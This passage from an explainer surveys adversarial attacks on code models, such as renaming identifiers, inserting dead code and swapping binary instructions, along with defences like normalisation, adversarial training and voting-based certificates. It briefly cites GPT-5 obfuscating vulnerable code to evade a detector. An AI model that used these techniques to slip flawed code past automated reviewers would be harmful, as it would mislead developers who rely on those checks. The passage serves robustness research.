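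The success of an attack depends on both the source model and the size of the victim. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, names computed on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 6% to 7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for names from the 14-billion-parameter model. In the *Acoda* tests, smaller victims were usually easier to fool, although Qwen2.5-Coder was an exception.

Wang and colleagues' attack on code search shows that even a small source model can be enough for some tasks. They gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of candidate functions and asked which one matched a description. The attack renamed identifiers in two irrelevant functions, which made up less than 10% of the input, so that they seemed to fit the description, and left the correct function unchanged. The table gives accuracy averaged over Python, C++, Java, Rust and TypeScript.

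| Setting | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Attack without gradients | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Attack without favouring words like those in the query | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Attack without the rule on naming style | 90.4% | 91.4% |

The style rule keeps the underscores and capital letters of the original names, so that `create_table` doesn't turn into a long jumble of letters. Dropping this rule slightly increased the attack's effect on the embedding models, which turn code into vectors, but cut its effect on the two generative models by about three quarters. The generative models were therefore much easier to mislead with plausible-looking names, so naturalness helps the attack even when no person will read the code.

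An attacker can also estimate in advance which altered functions will transfer to other models, because the gain in similarity on CodeT5+ correlated with the gains on Nomic-embed-code (0.62) and Voyage-code-3 (0.64). The altered functions remained effective when the query was reworded, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a developer's exact words.

### How well do current models cope with random changes?

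*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether 14 models could predict the output of short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark after the code was altered. Gemini 3 Pro coped well, but GPT-5.2 did not. In one test, the researchers replaced all the names with random ones from 50 popular Python projects. In another, they changed the structure, for instance by swapping loop types or adding dead code. They ran the altered programs to check that the output was unchanged.

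| Model | Original code | Random names | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 66.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 66.1% | 61.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |

Apart from GPT-5.2, the models lost only about three points on average when the names changed. GPT-5.2's much larger drop may have little to do with names. When Spiess and colleagues changed the prompt to mention types and exceptions, its accuracy on the original programs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. The benchmark's exact published form may have helped GPT-5.2, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training. The researchers also used each company's default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering.

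Names that point to a wrong meaning are a harder test than random ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on code whose names have been made uninformative or misleading. Performance generally fell, and the answers often moved towards what the misleading names suggested. The effect was smaller when the models had to infer a type they could work out from the nearby code.

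Type inference can still be sensitive to names. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) divides a model's accuracy after renaming by its accuracy before. The highest ratios were 64.3% for o3 and 61.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even these models lost more than a third of their original accuracy.

Training a model to reason before it answers seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. *Beyond True or False* (2026) applied 26 kinds of rewrite to small vulnerable programs and scored the reasoning in the models' reports. With one prompt, the score fell from 51.8 to 12.0 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 75.0 to 57.8 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. With another prompt, it fell from 68.9 to 44.2 for V3 and from 86.7 to 71.1 for R1.

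A small drop can also mean that a model did badly to begin with. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS lost an average of 27.2 F1 points on rewritten programs from Google Code Jam. It lost only 1.6 points on BigCloneBench, but it and the two other models compared there had started at F1 scores of 30 to 41.

Many developers now use a language model inside an agent, a program that lets the model read files, run code and try again. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the same models run inside a different agent. A result for a model on its own may therefore not apply to a coding tool built on it.

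There is little evidence on the most recent models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes six lines of vulnerable code that GPT-5 had obfuscated to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the code did but still reported no vulnerability. The mistake in this one example seems to have been one of judgement, since the obfuscation had not hidden the code's behaviour. There seem to be no published tests of how renaming or structural changes affect GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

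### Compiled programs leave few names to change

Renaming local variables does not work against a model that reads compiled programs, because the compiler has usually replaced their names with registers and memory addresses. The closest equivalent is swapping one register for another, but a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor has only 16 general-purpose registers, while an attacker renaming variables in source code can choose from thousands of names. Attacks on binaries therefore have to change the instructions or their order.

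In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight such changes on six specialised models that judge whether two compiled functions do the same thing. None of the six is a large language model. One change replaces `mov rax, 0` with `xor rax, rax`. Both set a register to zero, but the second also changes the processor's status flags, so the swap is safe only if no later instruction needs the old flags.

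The effect of structural changes depended on each model's input. Moving blocks of instructions around, with jumps added to keep the order of execution the same, cut the share of matching pairs that BinShot recognised from 97.2% to 3.6%. BinShot doesn't use the control-flow graph, which records how the blocks connect. The other five models lost at most 7 percentage points. Those five lost more, between 7 and 38 points, when instructions were replaced and reordered within blocks and registers were also swapped.

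Uhm and colleagues also made unrelated functions look alike by adding instructions that never run because a jump at the start of the function skips them. This is the binary version of dead-code insertion. The attack samples 20 candidate instructions at a time, keeps the one that raises the similarity score most and repeats. It succeeded in up to 100% of cases and added fewer than 15 instructions on average. The researchers assume the attacker sees only yes-or-no decisions from a service, but this search needs the similarity score for every candidate.

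## How can code models be made robust?

Renaming local variables can't change a code model's prediction if a tool replaces all local names with standard ones before the model reads the program. Images don't allow this defence. It protects only against renaming, and the model loses whatever it could have learned from the names. Other defences keep the names and make the model rely on them less, but they protect the model less reliably.

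### Giving every renaming the same input

Take this Python function:

```
def mean(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    return total / len(xs)
```

A normaliser gives each local variable a number:

```
def mean(v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v1:
        v2 += v3
    return v2 / len(v1)
```

Suppose an attacker renames `xs` to `t`, `total` to `key` and `x` to `ttypes`. The new names appear in the same places as the old ones, so the normaliser produces the same text. If N is the normaliser, x the original program and x′ the renamed one, then N(x′) = N(x), and M(N(x′)) = M(N(x)) for any model M. An attacker who has the model's weights and knows about the defence still gains nothing by renaming.

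A tool can give the same output for every renaming of a program, but no useful tool can do the same for small changes to pixels. Such a tool would have to give the same output for any two images whose pixel values differ by at most 8. A pixel can go from 0 to 255 in 32 such steps, so a chain of small changes connects any image to any other, and the tool would have to turn every image into the same one. Near-synonyms in text have a similar problem, since a chain of them can end far from the original meaning. Renaming avoids this problem because a program renamed many times is still a renaming of the original.

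An attacker can still change the normalised code. Adding the line `unused = 0` at the start of `mean` would renumber `v2` and `v3` as `v3` and `v4`. The normaliser above also leaves function names, comments and loop types unchanged, so the attacker can alter those too. Further rules could delete comments and unused variables or convert all loops to one form, but no set of rules can cover every rewrite that preserves behaviour. A normaliser that did so would give two programs the same output exactly when they behave the same. Comparing its outputs would then show whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

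The other drawback is that names carry useful information. When *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, replaced identifiers with neutral or random ones, every model tested did much worse, including Voyage-code-3 and Nomic-embed-code. The loss depends on the task. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022), renaming lowered average performance by 55.4% for function naming, 12.3% for code classification and 8.9% for defect detection.

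In *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves (2025) tried normalisation with Meta's language model LLaMA 3.2. Standardising the code before the model classified it made attacks on identifiers less effective but lowered overall accuracy.

### What it costs to hide the names

Part of this loss comes from giving a model code unlike its training data. Yefet and colleagues, who developed the DAMP attack, measured this on code2vec. They replaced every variable with the same "unknown" symbol, which removes more information than numbering because it hides which uses belong to the same variable. The table compares this with other defences. F1 measures accuracy without an attack, and the last two columns give DAMP's non-targeted success rates.

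| Defence | Needs retraining? | F1 | Renaming | Unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Hide all variables in use only | No | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide all variables in training and use | Yes | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide one variable if it is an outlier | No | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
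| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | Yes | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |

Hiding variable names from a code model lowers its F1 score by 20 points, or by about 10 if the model is also trained without them. Either defense reduces DAMP's success to zero because DAMP works by choosing a variable name, but neither would stop an attack that rewrites loops.

The undefended model has an F1 of 100 because Yefet and colleagues tested only on methods that it named correctly. This may exaggerate how much retraining reduces accuracy. Suppose the original model names 60 of 100 methods correctly. A retrained model also names 60 correctly, but six of them are methods that the original got wrong. Both models are 60% accurate overall, but the retrained model is only 90% accurate on the 60 methods that the original named correctly.

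Outlier detection measures how far each variable's vector is from the average vector of the other names and constants in the program. It hides only the farthest variable, and only if the distance is above 2.7. For example, if the farthest variable is at (4, 2) and the average is (1, 1), the distance is √10 ≈ 3.16 and the variable is hidden. If it were at (2, 3), the distance would be √5 ≈ 2.24 and it would stay visible. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also hides more harmless names.

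Outlier detection works better against some target labels than others. It cut DAMP's success rate from 89.6% to 0.02% when the attacker wanted the model to predict "mergeFrom", but only from 44.4% to 39.7% for "load". Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model but not the defence in front of it. They did not test how often an attack would succeed if the attacker knew about the threshold and searched only names that fall below it.

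### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on programs as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each program that the attack can find:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x′, y),

where the maximum is over all altered programs x′ in the attack space. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so the trainer runs an attack and uses its result. Yefet and colleagues ran one step of DAMP on each training example and added the loss on the altered program to the ordinary loss. This made training about three times slower.

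Adversarial fine-tuning did much worse. The researchers first trained the model normally, then gave it one pass through the training set using only altered programs. Its F1 score fell by 15 points, and renaming still fooled it 86.4% of the time. They found this surprising, and their experiment doesn't show whether more passes or a mixture of original and altered programs would have helped.

Srikant and colleagues got better results with adversarial training, which reduced the success rate of their strongest attack from 30.25% to 13.75% when the attack was limited to one site.

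The defender has an advantage over the attacker because training inputs don't have to correspond to real programs. SPACE, another form of adversarial training, shifts the embedding vectors directly, without having to find identifier names that match them.

Other studies report how many old failures the retrained model corrects. Yang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on examples from ALERT, and their accuracy on ALERT's adversarial examples rose by 87.59% and 92.32%, respectively. By definition, those examples had all fooled the original models, so accuracy started at zero and the percentages seem to be the shares that the fine-tuned models get right.

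Tian and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on CODA's examples corrected 62.19% of the failures found by CARROT, 65.67% of those found by ALERT and 73.95% of those found by CODA. The improvement thus extends to attacks the models were not trained on, though all three attacks rename identifiers.

Correcting old failures is easier than resisting a new attack. ALERT chose each name because it fooled the original model, and retraining changes which names fool the model. If a function has 1,000 possible names for a variable and retraining fixes the one that ALERT found, some of the other 999 may still work. The tester has to run the attack again on the retrained model to find out. Gonçalves reports that adversarial fine-tuning restored LLaMA 3.2's accuracy on altered code to about its level on clean code, but the fine-tuned model needs the same test before anyone can judge how well it resists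 a determined attacker.

### Ignoring most of the program

A model that reads a whole file can change its answer because of an edit hundreds of lines from the code it is making a prediction about. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) regard this as the main reason adversarial training alone was not enough in their experiments. Their models predict the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. In one example, renaming a parameter from `hex` to `color` made the model predict its type as number instead of string.

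In type prediction, an attacker can make some edits that would be invalid for most other tasks. Changing the number 2 to 7 or the string "get" to "load" changes what a program does but not its types, so the correct answer stays the same.

Their method has three parts besides ordinary training:

- The model may abstain. A second function scores how certain the model is, and the model gives an answer only if the score is above a threshold.
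- Adversarial training teaches the model to answer correctly or abstain on altered programs.
- A procedure called representation refinement removes the parts of the program that the prediction doesn't need.

For the refinement, Bielik and Vechev represent a program as a graph. Their network passes information along the edges, so a part of the program with no path to the prediction can't affect it. They look for the smallest set of edges that leaves the model's loss about the same:

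minimise Σ |α(x)| subject to Σ J(f(x), y) ≈ Σ J(f(α(x)), y),

where f is the model, α removes edges and |α(x)| is the number that remain. The gradient identifies the nodes that matter to a prediction, and an optimiser keeps the cheapest paths from them. Whether an edge stays depends only on the type of edge and the types of the two nodes it connects. If the decision depended on the whole program, an attacker could influence it from anywhere.

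In the line `v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, the model can predict that `parseInt` returns a number using only the function's name and its number of arguments, so the names `hex` and `radix` no longer matter. The method then writes the predicted type into the program and trains another model on the remaining cases. That model can learn that `v` has the same type as the value assigned to it.

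The table gives the results for the graph network GGNN. Robustness is the share of all cases in which no tested edit produces a wrong answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 52.1% |
| Adversarial | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| Full method, model always answers | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| Full method, model may abstain | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Under this definition, a case that the model gets wrong before any edit also counts against robustness. Among the cases it got right before any edit, the attack success rate fell from about 40% to 24% when the model always had to answer. Adversarial training alone raised robustness by at most 7 points in each of the five types of network.

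Abstentions inflate the 99% in the last row. The model abstained on about 70% of cases, and abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. A related network, GNT, answered 29.3% of cases correctly. In 90% of those, or about 26% of all cases, it kept giving the right answer under every tested edit. In the other 10% of its correct cases, an attacker could make it abstain. That may be acceptable if a person then checks the code, but an attacker could create a lot of work for that person.

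Bielik and Vechev's models might do worse against a stronger attack. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the pair used a greedy search with few candidates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use their own gradient attack for adversarial training, and they avoid the compute-heavy edge optimisation and don't have to train several models.

### Does training help against unfamiliar changes?

Adversarial training may teach a model to ignore one kind of edit without making it robust to others. Risse and Böhme tested this with six vulnerability detectors, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They altered the test functions with one transformation and trained each detector on functions that were unaltered, altered in the same way, or altered in a different way. The table gives the average change in score compared with ordinary training and testing.

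| Training data | Accuracy on Devign | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same transformation as in the test | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Different transformation | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Risse and Böhme found that training detectors on the transformation used in testing recovered most of the lost performance, averaging 69.0% and 66.2% of the loss on the two datasets. Training on a different transformation usually increased the loss, by an average of 30.2% and 77.5% respectively. These averages give each detector equal weight, however small its original loss, so the 77.5% corresponds to only 1.6 F1 points. On VulDeePecker, however, training on different transformations slightly helped GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa.

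Training on a mixture of transformations worked better. When Risse and Böhme left out only the transformation used in the test, training on the others recovered part of the lost performance on Devign. Some of that recovery may come from similar edits in the mixture, since several of their transformations insert comments or other text.

In earlier studies, fine-tuned models resisted attacks that were similar to the ones used in training, since both kinds replaced names in the code. Risse and Böhme note that Yang and colleagues trained on ALERT's names and tested on MHM's, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on gradient-chosen names and tested on random ones. These results show that training on one source of names can help with another, but not what will happen when an attacker rewrites a loop.

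The experiment used fixed edits and did not search for the most damaging version of each function. Renaming parameters or functions lowered accuracy by about one point or less, although optimised names can fool the same kinds of models far more often. Adding code from the training set as a comment lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 11.5 points. The experiment therefore measures how well training on one routine edit carries over to another, and a deliberate attack could do more harm.

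Robustness alone doesn't make a model useful, since one that labels every function "not vulnerable" is immune to all semantics-preserving transformations. Risse and Böhme therefore also tested whether detectors could distinguish about 13,100 vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Detectors trained on the ordinary Devign data averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set but only 43.4% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the pairs instead raised accuracy on pairs to 59.8% but lowered it to 55.9% on the ordinary test set.

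Errors in the data may lower all these scores. An examination of 100 functions labelled vulnerable could confirm a vulnerability in only 68. Even so, the detectors seem to have learned mostly from features that a patch leaves unchanged.

### Voting and guarantees

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, a defence that requires no training. It adapts randomised smoothing, which for images means adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the model's most common prediction. ENBECOME makes 100 copies of a program and randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters in 90% of the identifiers in each. It then takes the most common prediction across the copies. After such edits, names that an attacker has chosen carefully often no longer mislead the model.

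The table shows how often altered programs fooled CodeBERT on defect detection. RoPGen is a defence that trains on code rewritten in different styles.

| Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.1% | 20.5% | 23.4% | 8.8% |
| ALERT | 46.8% | 21.5% | 29.9% | 8.7% |
| CODA | 44.4% | 23.3% | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The ENBECOME paper's abstract reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy, but its results show a rise of the same size, from 61.86% to 62.15%. ENBECOME takes about 0.7 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the other two defences, although RoPGen needed 39 hours of training first. ENBECOME also reduced ALERT's success rate against two larger models, from 86.5% to 30.0% for StarCoder and from 68.7% to 28.7% for CodeLlama. Before any attack, however, both models were only about 50% accurate on a two-way task, so those results are weak evidence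 of how well ENBECOME would protect a useful model.

Han and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knows about the vote. Such an attacker could make random edits to each candidate name and keep the names that still fool the model. This would take many more queries, but attackers with their own copy of the model could run them for free.

A guarantee would settle the matter for the edits it covers. Han and colleagues describe their work as the first certified robustness for code models. They try to calculate a radius r for each program, such that changing up to r identifiers can't change the vote. Suppose a program has h identifiers and each copy leaves k of them untouched. The chance that at least one of the attacker's r changed names is among those k is

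β = 1 − C(h − r, k) ÷ C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If p is the probability that a random copy gets the right label, and testing many copies puts p between p_low and p_high, the certificate requires

p_low − β · p_high > 0.5.

With ten identifiers and one left untouched, β is r ÷ 10. If p lies between 0.90 and 0.95, the left side is 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.52 with four changed names and 0.425 with five, so the radius is 4. In the experiments, the radius averaged 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers for defect detection and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection.

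However, the published radii are not guarantees for the defence that Han and colleagues tested. The proof assumes that the original and attacked programs become identical once the defence has altered all the names that differ. This would be true if the defence replaced those names with a fixed placeholder, but ENBECOME only edits characters. It might change `array` to `arrQay` and `ttypes` to `ttyes`, which the model can still tell apart. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent. Without that step, the condition is p_low − β > 0.5, and the radius in the example falls to 3.

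Using placeholders would fix the larger problem but hide most names in every copy. Numbering the local variables already protects against any amount of local renaming with a single call to the model, so voting is worth the extra computation only if it preserves more accuracy than numbering. The certificate would also cover only changes to identifiers, so an attacker could still rewrite a loop or insert dead code.
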